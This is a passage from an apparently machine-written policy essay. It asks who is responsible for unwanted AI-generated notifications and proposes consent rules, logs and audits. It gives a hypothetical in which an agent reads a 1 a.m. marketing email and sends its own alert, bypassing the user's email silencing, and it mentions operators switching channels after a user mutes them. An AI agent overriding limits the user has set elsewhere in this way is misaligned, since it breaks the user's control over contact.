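The startup should bear most of the responsibility. It chose the software's goal, controls when messages are sent, has the records and benefits if the user replies. It is responsible even if nobody told the software to look for lonely people, because it rewarded the software for getting replies. It should get the user's consent and set quiet hours before sending such messages, and it should log every alert.

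The developer is much less to blame for the first message, because it received an ordinary request for one friendly sentence. Its share of responsibility grows as it learns more. If a user sends it screenshots of 20 night-time alerts and it keeps supplying the app without asking questions, it can no longer claim not to know. A complaints address and a contract term on unprompted contact would let it act without monitoring anyone's phone. It should also make sure operators know how to let the model return no message.

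If the model developer cuts off the startup, the startup can download another model and continue. The platform can stop the alerts no matter which model writes them, and it can combine complaints from people who don't know about each other. A button on the notification marked "unwanted at this hour" would give Apple or Google evidence about timing that they don't get when someone blocks notifications or mutes a channel. But if the platform stops the push notifications, the startup might send emails instead, so only a legal duty on the operator would cover both channels.

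A regulator therefore needs to define the duty in terms of the contact itself. Adam's Law will do part of this for children in California. A modest rule for adults could require consent to unprompted messages, an easy way to withdraw that consent, and delivery logs that regulators can inspect. Users would still decide whether they want a message at 1 a.m.

### An agent that decides when to write

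When a developer runs its own agent, as OpenAI does with dots, it is also the operator. It trains the model, sets how often the agent checks for news and sends the alerts, so it has nearly all the control and information. It therefore can't blame another company's scheduler or claim that it never saw the notification.

The concentration also removes a safeguard. A user of the startup's app could complain to the developer about the operator, but here both are the same company. Outside auditors and regulators therefore matter more, and they need records of the times the agent sent nothing as well as the messages it sent. If the agent wrote on two of its 48 checks, an auditor should be able to see what information it had on the other 46.

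Those silences matter because an agent can also harm someone by not writing, for example by failing to tell them that an interview has been moved earlier. A regulator that punished only unwanted alerts would push developers towards agents that rarely warn anyone. Auditors should sample both unwanted and missed alerts, and developers should test for both before release.

Other companies can also influence when the agent contacts the user. Suppose a shop emails a "last chance" offer at 1 a.m. The user has silenced email at night, but the agent reads the message, judges the discount useful and sends its own alert, so the offer gets through anyway. The developer is best placed to prevent this, by training the agent to treat marketing deadlines sceptically and to respect the limits users have set elsewhere.

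The platform can give the user finer control only if the developer cooperates. If the agent sends everything through one Android channel, muting offers will also mute news about the interview. The developer has to sort messages honestly into separate channels and reserve Apple's time-sensitive level for things that can't wait. The user can then allow schedule changes at 6 a.m. and silence offers.

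Fulfilling even a simple request to stop sending messages at night may depend on several parties. If the user makes the request in the chat, the model has to recognise it and the operator has to pass it to the scheduler. If the user silences the notification channel on an Android phone, the app can detect this, and the operator should treat it as a refusal and not open a new channel or switch to email. A regulator can require this, and the platform can punish apps that keep creating new channels.
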